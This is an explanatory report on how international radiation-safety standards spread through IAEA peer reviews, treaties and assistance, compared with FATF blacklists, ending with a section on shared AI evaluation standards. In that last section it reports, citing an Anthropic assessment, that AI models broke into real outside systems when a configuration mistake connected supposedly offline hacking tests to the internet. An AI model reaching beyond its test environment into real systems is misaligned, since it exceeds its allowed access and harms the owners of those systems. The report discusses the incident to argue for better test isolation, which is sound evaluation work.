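| Afterwards | The regulators write an action plan and submit it to the government |

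Officials do much of the work before the visiting team arrives. They compare their laws and procedures with the standards, collect evidence, and draft a plan to correct the weaknesses they find. The team then checks their account.

In Lithuania the team had twelve regulators from twelve countries, including Finland, India, Egypt and Singapore, plus an observer and two IAEA staff. They interviewed officials at both Lithuanian regulatory agencies and met the health ministry. They also watched Lithuanian inspectors work at Ignalina, in a private clinic's radiology department and at a calibration facility. The team could therefore see directly how Lithuania enforces its rules, but three inspections are a small sample, and inspectors are probably more thorough when foreign colleagues are watching.

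In the second week the team discussed its findings with the Lithuanian officials and gave them a draft to comment on. Each finding states what the team observed, which passage in the standards applies, and what the country should do. In a recommendation the team asks for a specific change, while in a suggestion it only asks the regulator to consider one. The team can also record a good practice for other countries to copy. It gave Lithuania five recommendations and eight suggestions, and recorded two good practices.

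The IAEA warns against using these totals to compare countries. A mission to a country with dozens of reactors has far more to examine than one to Lithuania, so a longer list of recommendations may only reflect a larger industry.

### How a voluntary standard becomes a reason to change the law

One of the five recommendations Lithuania received concerned emergency workers, such as firefighters who enter a building after a radiation accident. Under GSR Part 7, the IAEA's standard on emergencies, only volunteers may do work that might expose them to more than 50 mSv. Lithuania's basic radiation protection rules, HN 73:2018, required volunteers only above 100 mSv. A firefighter given a task with an expected dose of 70 mSv could refuse it under the IAEA standard, but the Lithuanian rule did not guarantee that right.

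The team recommended that RSC align its criteria with the paragraph of GSR Part 7 that contains the 50 mSv figure. Lithuania's figure of 100 mSv matched a binding EU directive on radiation protection, so EU law did not require this change. Lithuania can adopt the IAEA figure without breaking that directive, because a rule that requires volunteers above 50 mSv also requires them above 100 mSv.

The recommendation has no legal force, but it starts an official process. According to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026), the two regulators will prepare an action plan for carrying out the recommendations and suggestions, which then goes to the government. When the mission began, VATESI announced that the European Commission and other EU governments would also receive the report, and that its results would influence international opinion of Lithuania's nuclear safety.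 Officials therefore have to respond to a documented shortcoming, even though the standard behind it is voluntary. Those who already wanted the stricter rule can also use the report to persuade a minister.

This recommendation could become unusually good evidence of what a review achieves. In Estonia, obligations under EU law made the IAEA's influence hard to isolate. If Lithuania adopts the 50 mSv figure, however, the directive can't be the reason, and the review will be the most likely reason. But as of July 2026, the regulators had not yet written the action plan.

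Some of the other changes the reviewers asked for are harder to credit to them. For example, they recommended that VATESI make sure emergency exercises test every necessary task over time, and that it judge some exercises against criteria set in advance. Lithuania had already listed this problem in the plan it drew up for the mission, so the reviewers were confirming a weakness that local officials had found. However, the officials might not have looked for it without a mission to prepare for.

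The effect of an earlier review, in Lithuania in 2016, is similarly unclear. A follow-up team found that the country had integrated the IAEA standards better into its law on radiation protection, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes virtual mission to assess safety in Lithuania*. The current radiation protection act dates from June 2018. But EU members also had a 2018 deadline to put the radiation protection directive into national law, so Lithuania would have had to revise its rules even without the review. Its new rules on emergency workers followed the directive rather than the IAEA standards.

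Still, the 2026 team found that Lithuania routinely writes IAEA standards into its legislation, either word for word or by reference.

### What happened to the recommendations in Belgium and Japan

A follow-up team checks what a country has done about each finding and closes the findings it considers resolved. In Belgium, the 2023 mission made 17 recommendations and 15 suggestions. *IAEA Praises Belgium’s Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety* (Dalton, 2026) reports that the follow-up team closed eight of the recommendations and 14 of the suggestions.

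After about three years, Belgium had resolved 93% of the suggestions but only 47% of the recommendations. One possible reason is that a regulator can satisfy a suggestion by considering it, while some recommendations need money or a decision from ministers. The 2023 team had asked Belgium to secure enough funding and expertise for its regulator and to make timely decisions on nuclear policy. But Dalton doesn't identify the nine recommendations that remained open, so this explanation is uncertain.

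Reviewers can also close a recommendation before the underlying problem is solved. The follow-up team praised the Belgian regulator's staffing plan and systematic training. Both should improve inspections, but a plan can satisfy reviewers some time before the new inspectors start work.

A review can achieve little if the government ignores it, as happened in Japan. A 2007 mission commended Japan for updating its laws and institutions to strengthen nuclear safety, according to the IAEA. The mission also raised a problem with inspections, but Japan never acted on it, a Japanese regulator told the Associated Press (2016). In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Investigators later blamed factors including complacency, collusion between regulators and industry, and a failure to keep up with international safety standards.

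Japan then replaced its regulator. In January 2016 an IAEA mission found the new body independent and transparent, but again raised problems with inspections. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the mission urged the government to amend the nuclear safety law to make on-site checks more effective and flexible. The mission made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. The industry association JAIF reported that by the 2020 follow-up, the regulator had been reviewing its inspection system and revising its rules on radiation sources. The IAEA team found that Japan had acted on many of the earlier findings.

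Japan responded to the second warning about inspections but not to the first. Between the two, it suffered a major accident, set up a new regulator and came under intense public scrutiny. Any of these could explain the different response better than the wording of the recommendation. The 2007 review also shows the risk of relying on praise, since the laws and institutions it commended failed to prevent the accident four years later.

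### The weaknesses that missions keep finding

In its 2025 safety review, the IAEA reported that missions continued to call for regulators to have more independence, staff and expertise, and for better regulations and licensing procedures. The previous year's missions also found regulators struggling to plan future staffing, document their procedures and work with other authorities. Some lacked adequate regulations on the radiation exposure of workers and patients.

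Staffing is a problem outside poor countries too. In July 2025 (IAEA, 2025), a 24-member team visited China, which had 59 reactors in operation, up from 32 at its previous review in 2016, and another 32 under construction. According to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*, the team considered the regulator strong and competent but said it would need many more trained people. The team also asked China to improve its procedures for keeping rules and guides in line with the latest IAEA standards. Botswana's regulations had also fallen behind the standards, so even a large regulator needs a system for noticing when they change.

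In Jordan, which has a research reactor and is considering small power reactors, a team of 12 foreign experts and three IAEA staff completed a mission in November 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026) reports that the team called the framework "well-established" and noted seven areas of good performance, including work on radon and communication with the public. The team also wanted Jordan to carry out its main regulatory tasks more consistently and effectively, strengthen particular safety requirements, develop its management system and modernise its records. The full report was due in about three months.

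Even the IAEA has received such advice about the internal regulator for its own radiation work. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, the review team recommended checking whether the regulator had enough staff and money, and suggested formal arrangements to protect its independence.

A regulator's independence is difficult to judge from outside. In Lithuania, the health ministry funds the regulator, RSC, and finances some of the hospitals that RSC regulates. A minister could in theory discourage RSC from demanding expensive repairs at those hospitals. The review team accepted the arrangement because RSC's money comes from the state budget while the hospitals' comes mainly from a health insurance fund, and only the minister is responsible for both. The team was judging how the arrangement was set up, and would have found it much harder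 to discover that an inspector had dropped a case under pressure.

These findings come from a small group of countries. The IAEA conducted four full missions and three follow-ups in 2024, and had more than 21 requests for missions in 2025 and 2026. It recommends a review every ten years, which would require 18 full missions a year if all 180 members took part. At the 2024 rate, fewer than a quarter of members would be reviewed in a decade.

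Most countries also choose whether to be reviewed. EU members have less choice, because the Euratom directive on nuclear safety requires them to invite an international peer review at least every ten years. Elsewhere, a government with a neglected regulator can avoid review by not inviting a mission. The known weaknesses may therefore understate the problems in countries that have never had a mission. Some states planning a first reactor invite a mission only in the last phase of preparation, so the IAEA now offers a version that covers the first two phases to encourage states to invite missions earlier.

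### Can review work without penalties?

*The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, New York University Law Review, 1997) reports that the IAEA never used its 1960 rules to carry out an uninvited safety inspection. When the agency revised the rules in 1976, it replaced the word "inspections" with "safety missions". The new rules still allowed the agency to start a mission itself, but by 1997 it had not done so.

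Washington argued that reviews could nevertheless encourage countries to follow international standards. The reviewers are professional peers, and the process avoids confrontation. Peer pressure and public scrutiny give a government reasons to act, even though nobody can punish it for refusing. The article examined visits to nuclear plants and reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. IRRS missions, which began later and focus on regulators, use the same collegial approach.

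Officials may speak more openly to peer reviewers who can't penalize them, but outside pressure depends on others learning what the reviewers found. A government that expects an embarrassing report might hide its problems or avoid the review.

Lithuania fits the optimistic account well. Its officials disclosed the weakness in their emergency exercises before the team arrived, and VATESI then published the whole report. Lithuania also sent an expert on the mission to Jordan about six months after its own, and five countries, including Finland and Egypt, had experts on both teams. Such repeated contact may spread good ideas and make it embarrassing to ignore advice. It could also make reviewers lenient, since the same colleagues may review them in a few years.

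Belgium's record supports the argument less strongly. Peer review may have helped Belgium resolve eight recommendations, but nine remained open after three years. Belgium might have made some of the changes anyway, because it was reconsidering its plan to abandon nuclear power and needed a regulator able to oversee reactors for longer.

The Japanese case suggests that collegial review is not enough on its own, because the 2007 mission had little effect on inspections. It fits better with Washington's point about public scrutiny, which was far greater by 2016. But the Fukushima disaster gave Japan a strong reason to reform its inspections whether or not foreign experts asked for it, so the later changes can't show how much the review contributed.

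A fairer test would follow individual recommendations in many countries and compare those that governments published with those they kept confidential. If publication adds pressure, governments should resolve the published ones sooner. Governments may prefer to publish reports they can easily act on, so the comparison would have to account for that.

### What hospital workers say about the rules

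Review teams spend most of their time with officials. Researchers studying whether workers follow the rules have mostly asked the workers themselves.

Shungube and Khoza (2024), in *Compliance with radiation protection among radiographers in Eswatini public health facilities*, interviewed 13 of the 45 radiographers who had worked in Eswatini's public facilities for at least two years. They chose participants from all four regions and stopped when the interviews no longer produced new information. The radiographers knew the standards for protecting patients, but compliance was "a personal decision" because they were under no obligation to comply.

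Some of the obstacles were outside their control. Lead shields were defective or unavailable, and some X-ray departments were badly designed. Staff without the authority to request X-rays also asked for examinations that patients didn't need. Besides a national rule requiring shielding, a hospital would need money to replace the shields and an inspector to check that it had done so.

Shungube and Khoza also describe similar findings from other countries. Radiographers in Lagos knew a lot about radiation safety but often didn't apply it, and many of their X-ray machines were outdated. A South African study found that radiographers treated compliance as a personal choice, partly because they were rushed or lacked resources. But researchers judged compliance satisfactory in central Ghana.

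Gaps also occur in rich countries with established regulators. Britain has detailed regulations on radiation at work, which its Health and Safety Executive enforces. Yet *A survey of UK standards of radiation protection amongst orthopaedic surgeons* found that 67% of consultants and 86% of resident doctors considered the protection of healthcare staff inadequate, and 67% and 77% respectively had no confidence in their employers' monitoring of exposure. These are opinions, and a surgeon who worries about radiation may still receive a low dose. But they suggest that an enforced law doesn't guarantee good practice in the operating theatre.

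Even a binding directive doesn't guarantee full implementation. *Education and training in radiation protection in Europe* surveyed professionals on how far their countries had implemented the EU's duties on training. Of the respondents, 85% reported full or partial implementation of the duty to ensure that medical staff have adequate training, and 61% reported the same for the weaker duty to encourage radiation courses in medical and dental schools. Both figures probably overstate implementation, since "partly implemented" could cover anything from one optional lecture to an almost complete programme. The survey also had few responses, and many came from only five countries.

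*Radiation protection infrastructure-challenges in developing countries* (Adhikari, Boersma and colleagues, 2021) draws on a special session at an international congress. Its contributors included specialists from Nepal, Suriname, Tunisia and Mongolia, and one from the IAEA. The paper identifies a lack of commitment from senior levels of government, the need for an independent regulator, and shortages of qualified staff and of equipment to measure doses and calibrate instruments. It also calls for regulators to concentrate on the greatest risks, and proposes regional networks in which countries could share resources and isolated specialists could support one another.

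This account agrees closely with the IRRS findings, but the two are not fully independent because people involved in the IAEA's work contributed to both. A congress session can also identify common problems without showing how many countries have each one.

### From awareness to lower doses

*An Africa point of view on quality and safety in imaging*, by Kawooya, Kisembo and colleagues (2022), is the review that most closely links assistance, imaging practice and patients' doses. IAEA technical projects reach up to 45 African countries, and the agency has helped train health workers there. The review describes considerable progress over ten years in awareness, training and the use of guidance. A study in one Ugandan hospital, for example, found that training the doctors who request scans could improve their awareness of radiation protection by 30%.

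Changes in daily practice were less encouraging. In an unpublished survey of ten African countries, only two had guidelines to help doctors decide when a patient needs a scan, although all ten were willing to use them. Studies cited in the review put inappropriate use of imaging at 80 to 90% in some countries, a problem that shielding X-ray rooms does not address.

Kawooya and colleagues also describe work on diagnostic reference levels, which are benchmark doses for common examinations. A hospital that regularly exceeds the benchmark for a chest scan should find out why and see whether it can get an adequate image with less radiation. Several African countries began setting national levels through IAEA regional projects. Algeria and Egypt have established theirs for adult CT scans, while Ghana, Kenya, Namibia and Senegal have started a joint study.

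These benchmarks help in judging the assistance because countries must measure doses to set them. If a country repeated the measurements some years later and typical doses had fallen, that would be better evidence of safer practice than interviews. Linking the fall to IAEA help would still require comparing the results with those of unassisted hospitals and allowing for newer scanners, which can reduce doses without any change in the rules.

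Interviews and questionnaires are better suited to finding out whether a lead apron is missing, whether workers have been trained and why they sometimes skip a precaution. They are less reliable about how often workers skip it, since people may forget or want to make a good impression. The Eswatini radiographers' admissions are still fairly credible, because they had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. But 13 people chosen by the researchers can't establish what share of the country's radiographers follow the rules.

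Knowledge is an even more indirect measure. *A survey on radiation protection awareness at various hospitals in Karachi, Pakistan* reports on questionnaires given to 165 radiation workers at more than fifty facilities in 2020. The study was designed to reflect IAEA standards and national regulations. Such a survey can show whether the content of the standards has reached hospital staff, but the results from Eswatini and Lagos suggest that good scores may not lead to good practice.

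Physical checks avoid some of these difficulties. Shungube and Khoza cite a study of hospitals in Mashhad, Iran, which found that 13% of protective garments and shields had unacceptable lead protection and needed replacing. An inspector could repeat that test every year to see whether the proportion fell, without relying on anyone's memory.

None of these surveys compared doses or accidents before and after a country received IAEA assistance. Accidents would be particularly hard to use as a measure because serious ones are rare, and a small country might go many years without one whether its regulation was good or bad. A new regulator may also make hospitals report incidents they previously kept quiet, which would raise the official count even as safety improved.

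## Assistance compared with treaties, trade rules and outside pressure

Assistance makes it easier for a government to write a radiation law, but treaties and outside pressure give it stronger reasons to do so. The IAEA's transport rules spread to nearly every country because aviation and shipping treaties made them compulsory, and money-laundering standards spread under the threat of a blacklist. Both methods changed laws more reliably than they changed practice.

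### Four ways policies spread

Political scientists commonly distinguish four ways in which a policy passes from one government to another.

- **Coercion:** a stronger government or an international body punishes refusal, or makes adoption a condition of something the government wants.
- **Competition:** a government adopts the policy because it would otherwise lose trade or investment to places that have it.
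- **Learning:** officials see evidence that the policy worked elsewhere.
- **Imitation:** a government copies another because it wants to resemble it, without judging whether the policy worked.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found signs of all four mechanisms in the anti-smoking rules of 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000. Large cities were better at learning from others' experience, while small ones were more likely to imitate. Countries may behave differently from cities, but Botswana's near-copy of an IAEA sample looks more like imitation than learning.

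IAEA assistance can work in several of these ways. Training helps officials learn, and model regulations make imitation easy. The agency's policy is not to buy radioactive sources for countries with inadequate safety arrangements, which is mild coercion if that word covers conditions on aid.

| Route | Legal force | Main mechanism | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA assistance | Binding only for assisted operations | Learning and imitation | Possible loss of equipment |
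| Transport regulations | Binding by air and sea through other treaties | Coercion and competition | Carriers refuse the shipment |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Binding, but general | Learning | Criticism from other parties |
| Code of Conduct on radioactive sources | None | Learning and imitation | Possible difficulty importing sources |
| Euratom directive | Binding on EU members | Coercion | Court action and possible fines |
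| Money-laundering standards | None | Coercion and competition | Blacklisting and costlier banking |

"Coercion" fits the Euratom directive only loosely, because EU governments chose to join the system and helped to write its rules.

### How the transport regulations became binding

The IAEA first published transport regulations in 1961. They set requirements for packaging, labelling and documents, with stronger packages for more hazardous contents. The regulations are only recommendations for states, and the IAEA's *Legally Binding and Non-Binding International Instruments and Regulations Concerning the Safe Transport* (2017) lists them among the non-binding texts.

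The IAEA's voluntary transport regulations acquire legal force through other organisations. A United Nations committee includes them in its Model Regulations on dangerous goods, which aren't binding either. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization then incorporate the Model Regulations into their own rules for aircraft and ships. According to the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* page, both sets of rules are mandatory worldwide. Each government sets its own rules for land transport, although European agreements cover international journeys by road and rail.

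The UN committee dates from 1953, when goods moving between ships, trains and aircraft often needed new labels and sometimes new packaging for each stage. Harmonised rules could reduce costs as well as accidents, so governments and carriers had a commercial reason to want them. In 1994 the committee decided to recast its recommendations as model regulations that others could use directly. A paper from the United Nations (1997) describes how the drafters fitted in the IAEA's text. For example, they moved its criteria and tests for types of radioactive material into the chapter on classification, and put some of its informative passages in the accompanying recommendations. This was much like adapting a model regulation to national law, except that specialists did it once for everybody.

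Suppose a hospital in a country with no radiation law orders a cobalt source from abroad. The manufacturer still has to use an approved package with the right labels and papers, or no airline or shipping line may carry it. The rules therefore protect people along most of the route, even without a national law. Protection is less certain once a lorry collects the package, because national law governs that part of the journey.

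An older IAEA account described the regulations as the basis of transport rules in essentially all member states. A government that takes no interest in the Basic Safety Standards faces no comparable pressure to adopt them, because a radiotherapy machine that stays in one hospital never has to meet a foreign carrier's requirements, and neither do the hospital's dose records.

The transport route also handles updates better. The UN, aviation and maritime texts normally change every two years, so a shipper has to follow the new edition even if national regulations, like Botswana's, still cite an old one.

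### A treaty without detailed standards

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in 1994, covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its binding obligations draw largely on a voluntary text, the 1993 IAEA publication *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*. But the parties accepted only that text's general principles. The preamble describes a commitment to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards", and mentions international safety guidelines only as a source of guidance that changes from time to time.

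The negotiators left out the detailed standards to avoid a "stagnation of nuclear safety", according to the IAEA Bulletin (1998). Treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed rule written into the treaty in 1994 might have stayed there long after engineers had found a better one. However, leaving the standards out also lets a party disregard a particular IAEA standard without clearly breaking the treaty.

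Every three years, each party has to report on how it has met its obligations. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss it at a review meeting in Vienna. The convention has no penalties. Its supporters call it an "incentive" convention, because they expect governments to improve safety when their peers are watching. According to an IAEA brochure, parties can use the reports to check whether countries with nuclear programmes meet international standards, so the standards can still play a part in the review.

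The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety shows uneven participation at the April 2026 meeting. Of the 98 parties, 13 submitted no report and 11 submitted theirs late. Eleven parties did not attend, and eight others attended but gave no presentation. A third asked no written questions. The rest asked 5,481 and received answers to all but 79. The countries that take part therefore take the review seriously, but a binding duty to report did not make every party submit one.

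None of the 13 that failed to report has a nuclear power plant. A small ministry may see little point in writing a long report about plants its country doesn't have, or may have nobody to write it. The parties asked the IAEA to continue its training before the next meeting, which suggests they saw lack of capacity as part of the problem.

### Do voluntary texts do better than treaties?

Between 2003 and early 2009, 94 states backed the voluntary Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, while ten joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Tonhauser used this as an example of a voluntary text gaining support faster than a treaty.

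The dates on Overheid.nl's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* page, part of the Dutch government's treaty database, show nine new parties in that period rather than ten.

| Period | New supporters of the Code | New parties to the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2003 | Revised Code not yet approved | 54 |
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 94 | 9 |
| After March 2009 | 59, to August 2025 | 35, to April 2026 |
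| Total | 153 | 98 |

Tonhauser compared the Code's first years, when the most willing governments could all sign up at once, with a period when most of the countries with the clearest reason to join the convention had already done so. By May 1998, 27 of the 31 countries with a working power reactor were parties to the convention. Judging by the later dates of joining, the other four were Armenia, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. Armenia and the United States joined before the revised Code existed, and Kazakhstan shut its reactor in 1999, so India, which joined in 2005, was the only country with a working reactor that had still not joined when the Code was revised.

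Since March 2009, support for the Code has grown by 63% and membership of the convention by 56%. Support for the Code still grew faster, but most of its apparent advantage came from the choice of starting date. The Code also concerns far more countries.

Tonhauser's paper also includes a fairer comparison, with the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which deals with theft and sabotage. Over the same period, 47 states joined it. That is half the Code's total but about five times the nuclear safety treaty's, so the treaty form alone can't explain why the safety treaty gained members so slowly.

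Joining the convention also requires more of a government than backing the Code. A government backs the Code by writing to the IAEA's Director General. Joining the convention usually requires approval at home, often by parliament, and brings a duty to report. Even so, some governments seem to have joined without being ready for that duty. Of the 13 parties that sent no report in 2026, ten had joined after March 2009. Those ten make up 29% of the parties that joined after that date, while 5% of the 63 older parties sent no report.

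A letter of support is even weaker evidence of what happens in hospitals and factories. NTI (2023) warned that where the law does not require adequate protection of radioactive sources, the barriers to a determined terrorist remain "frighteningly low". The IAEA publishes which states have backed the Code, named a contact point and answered a questionnaire on imports and exports. Judging whether these states' sources are any safer would require inspection records or evidence about locks and guards.

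Trade may also explain some of the Code's success. Under its guidance on imports and exports, before a country approves the export of a dangerous source, it should consider whether the importing country can manage the source safely. A government that needs such sources for its hospitals therefore has a reason to show support for the Code. The guidance is voluntary, so the pressure depends on exporting countries following it.

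Tonhauser's example is also a voluntary text that states agreed on, whereas they recently failed to agree on a code of conduct for refused shipments of radioactive material. Ports, airports and carriers often refuse such shipments even when they comply with every rule, and an IAEA working group set up in 2023 drafted the code to address this. *IAEA Co-Chair’s Report*, published by the nuclear transport industry body WNTI, records that only some states at a July 2024 meeting considered a code an effective instrument. States did not adopt it, and World Nuclear News' *Multinational effort to tackle denial and delay of shipments of radioactive material* reports that the organisers turned to a non-binding joint statement instead. Hunt (2026), in *White Paper aims to facilitate safe and secure transport of radioactive materials*, describes a further set of recommendations that September, by which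 time the problem had been under discussion for more than twenty years.

### The Euratom directive

In the EU, radiation protection standards are compulsory. Euratom issued its first directive on basic safety standards in 1959, a year before the IAEA's Board approved the agency's first health and safety measures. The current directive, from December 2013, covers largely the same subjects as the IAEA's Basic Safety Standards, which the European Commission co-sponsors.

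The directive gave governments until 6 February 2018 to change their laws. If a government misses such a deadline, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine. Northern Ireland introduced its new dose limit for the lens of the eye because of the 2018 deadline.

However, a binding rule isn't always the stricter one, as Lithuania's threshold for emergency volunteers showed. The European survey on radiation training also suggested that a deadline for changing the law doesn't guarantee that practice changes.

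Few other regions could copy this arrangement, because it depends on a court and a commission that governments have already agreed to obey. Outside its borders, the EU has to rely on persuasion and assistance. In a statement to the IAEA's Board in September 2026 (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*), the EU urged states to join the safety conventions and take an active part in their reviews. It also described its spending on assistance, including support for master's programmes in nuclear safety for partner countries.

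### Money-laundering standards and the blacklist

The best evidence on outside pressure comes from finance. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, to combat money laundering. Under its recommendations, first issued in 1990, governments should make laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. No treaty makes them binding. Like the IAEA's standards, they come with peer reviews, and the International Monetary Fund and other bodies offer model laws and drafting help.

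Unlike the IAEA, the FATF also published a blacklist. From 2000 it assessed 47 countries and territories, most of them non-members, against 25 criteria and listed 23 as "non-cooperative". Banks elsewhere had to treat business with those places as risky, which made payments slower and more expensive. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama were on the first list in June 2000, and all four changed their laws enough to be removed within a year. Myanmar was the last of the 23 to be removed, in October 2006.

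By comparison, countries in the IAEA's radiation protection programme took six years on average to put a law and a regulatory system in place. The gap overstates the effect of pressure, because setting up a working regulator takes longer than passing a financial law. The four places that left the list first were also financial centres, with plenty of lawyers and a lot of business to lose.

In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion*, Sharman (2008) used interviews and observation to study why developing countries had adopted anti-money-laundering policies despite little evidence that they worked. By then more than 170 countries had adopted them. He traced their spread to coercion, competition for investors and imitation. Some governments legislated because they feared being blacklisted, and others because they wanted to look respectable to foreign investors. Learning played little part,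 so the number of adopters is weak evidence that the policies are good.

Morse (2019) tested the effect of pressure statistically in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She compared countries on the FATF's list of non-compliers from 2010 to 2015 with other countries, tracking when each made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF required. Listed countries were more likely to change their laws, and international banks moved resources away from them. The FATF didn't choose countries at random, and those with the weakest laws had the most to change, so listing may not explain the whole difference. But the banks' response is a plausible explanation of how a non-binding standard could get a reluctant government to change its laws.

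The effect on practice was much smaller. In its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF judged that 76% of countries had satisfactorily written its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. For rules on finding out who really owns a company, 52% of the 120 jurisdictions assessed had the necessary laws, but only 9% were applying them effectively. A government that legislates to get off a list has reason to concentrate on passing statutes, because assessors can check those more easily than investigators' work.

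### Does borrowed law work less well?

Law copied under pressure or for convenience may fit badly, and lawyers have long debated how much this matters. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003) tested this question in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, using data from 49 countries. They separated countries that had developed their own legal systems from those that had received one from abroad, often through colonisation. They called a country in the second group receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did.

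They then measured how well each country's legal institutions worked, combining five ratings from the 1980s and 1990s: the effectiveness of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. Countries that had received foreign law without adapting it or being familiar with it scored worse than both other groups. How a country had received its law mattered more than whether that law came from England, France, Germany or Scandinavia. Poorly received law was also associated with lower national income, through its effect on institutions.

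This supports the IAEA's advice to adapt its models and Stoiber's warning against copying another state's law. It also suggests that a lawyer who helps local officials rework a text may be more useful than the text itself. Botswana's drafters, who left out the IAEA's explanatory notes, could have benefited from such help.

The study is less informative about radiation rules. It compared whole legal systems, many of them received in the nineteenth century, and relied on the researchers' judgement of which countries counted as receptive. Settler countries such as Australia and Canada may have had better courts for reasons unrelated to how they received English law. A dose limit also needs less adapting than contract law, because radiation affects a worker's eyes in the same way everywhere. The transplant problem is most likely to affect the parts of a radiation law that depend on local institutions,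 such as the rules on who may close a hospital department and how the hospital can appeal.

### What assistance can do alone, and what it can't

On its own, assistance can supply wording, training and outside comments to a government that already wants a law. This can shorten the drafting and bring the law closer to the IAEA standards, especially in a country with few specialists. In Botswana, an IAEA text became national law almost in full without a treaty requiring it, whether or not the agency helped. None of the evidence shows assistance alone persuading an unwilling government to regulate radiation, or making any government keep its rules up to date.

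When a state has joined a treaty, assistance helps its government do what it has promised. Treaties and assistance are hard to separate, because IAEA (2022) describes legislative assistance as helping states meet their obligations under treaties they have joined or intend to join. It also says that joining the Convention on Nuclear Safety may bring more assistance to states with limited resources, so treaties and assistance can each lead to the other, as in El Salvador. The 13 missing reports suggest that a treaty duty achieves little if the responsible ministry can't or won't carry it out, and training could help ministries that can't.

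The IAEA's influence as a buyer of equipment weakens once a radioactive source has arrived. Transport rules don't have this problem because carriers check every new shipment, but the rules apply only during the journey.

A sanction can make a government act when assistance would not, and drafting help then lets it comply sooner and with a better-written law. The money-laundering record suggests that this combination can get laws passed around the world within about twenty years, but that enforcement will lag far behind unless somebody pays for investigators and keeps checking their work. Researchers could estimate what drafting help adds by comparing blacklisted countries that received it with those that didn't, controlling for how many lawyers each country already had.

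## Shared AI evaluation standards and the help governments now get

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes, completed its first joint guidance on testing language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The guidance covers how to plan, run and record a test, but it doesn't specify which dangers to test for or what scores should concern a regulator. It therefore gives a government much less to copy than the sample regulations that Botswana turned into law. Governments can already get free testing software and work alongside more experienced institutes, but the United Nations' assistance plans concern AI capacity in general.

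### What an evaluation standard has to fix

Suppose a government asks two laboratories to test whether a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers. Their results may not be comparable unless they agree on the points below in advance.

| Element | What the standard has to settle |
|---|---|
| Capability or hazard | Which ability or danger the test measures |
| Tools and effort | Which software, instructions and computing allowance the model gets |
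| Attempts | How many tries it gets, and whether one success is enough |
| Scoring | Who or what decides that a try succeeded |
| Uncertainty | How far chance could have moved the score |
| Isolation | Whether the model can reach real systems during the test |
| Reporting | Which settings and results the tester has to disclose |

The hazard is probably the hardest of these to define. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks testers to decide why they are running a test, define precisely what they are measuring and explain how their questions relate to real use. Even a well-defined test can be hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily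 dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions correctly but be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

The first half of that argument holds only if the testers gave the model a fair chance. A model that failed because it ran out of computing allowance, or because the instructions were unclear, may still be dangerous. Testers therefore try to bring out a model's best performance, which they call capability elicitation. The network wants them to judge answers by the same criteria for every model, but accepts that they may need to word the instructions differently for each one. They should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

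Isolating a test protects people outside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the AI developer's models broke into real outside systems after a configuration mistake connected supposedly offline tests to the internet. A standard could require testers to check the connection before each run. It would also have to specify when a test may use the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used to allow internet access by default in its hacking tests but no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

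### How the number of attempts changes a result

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a practice network on any one try, and the tries are independent. Over ten tries, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A laboratory that allows one try could honestly report that the model usually fails, while a laboratory that allows ten could report that it almost always succeeds. If success meant breaking in on all ten tries, the chance would be about six in a million (0.3¹⁰).

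Which figure matters depends on the use. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, while a hospital that wants a model to read dose records needs it to be right every time.

The 97% figure also depends on the tries being independent, and an average over many tasks may not show whether they are. For example, two models could both score 30% on the same 100 tasks.

| Measure | Has a 30% chance on every task | Always solves the same 30 tasks |
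|---|---|---|
| Average score on one try | 30% | 30% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten tries | About 97% | 30% |
| Tasks solved on all ten tries | Almost none | 30% |

If a standard required only the average score, these two models would look identical. To tell them apart, testers would have to repeat each task and report the results task by task.

Real models show the same problem on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. Across the 18 models, the gap between lenient and strict scoring ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

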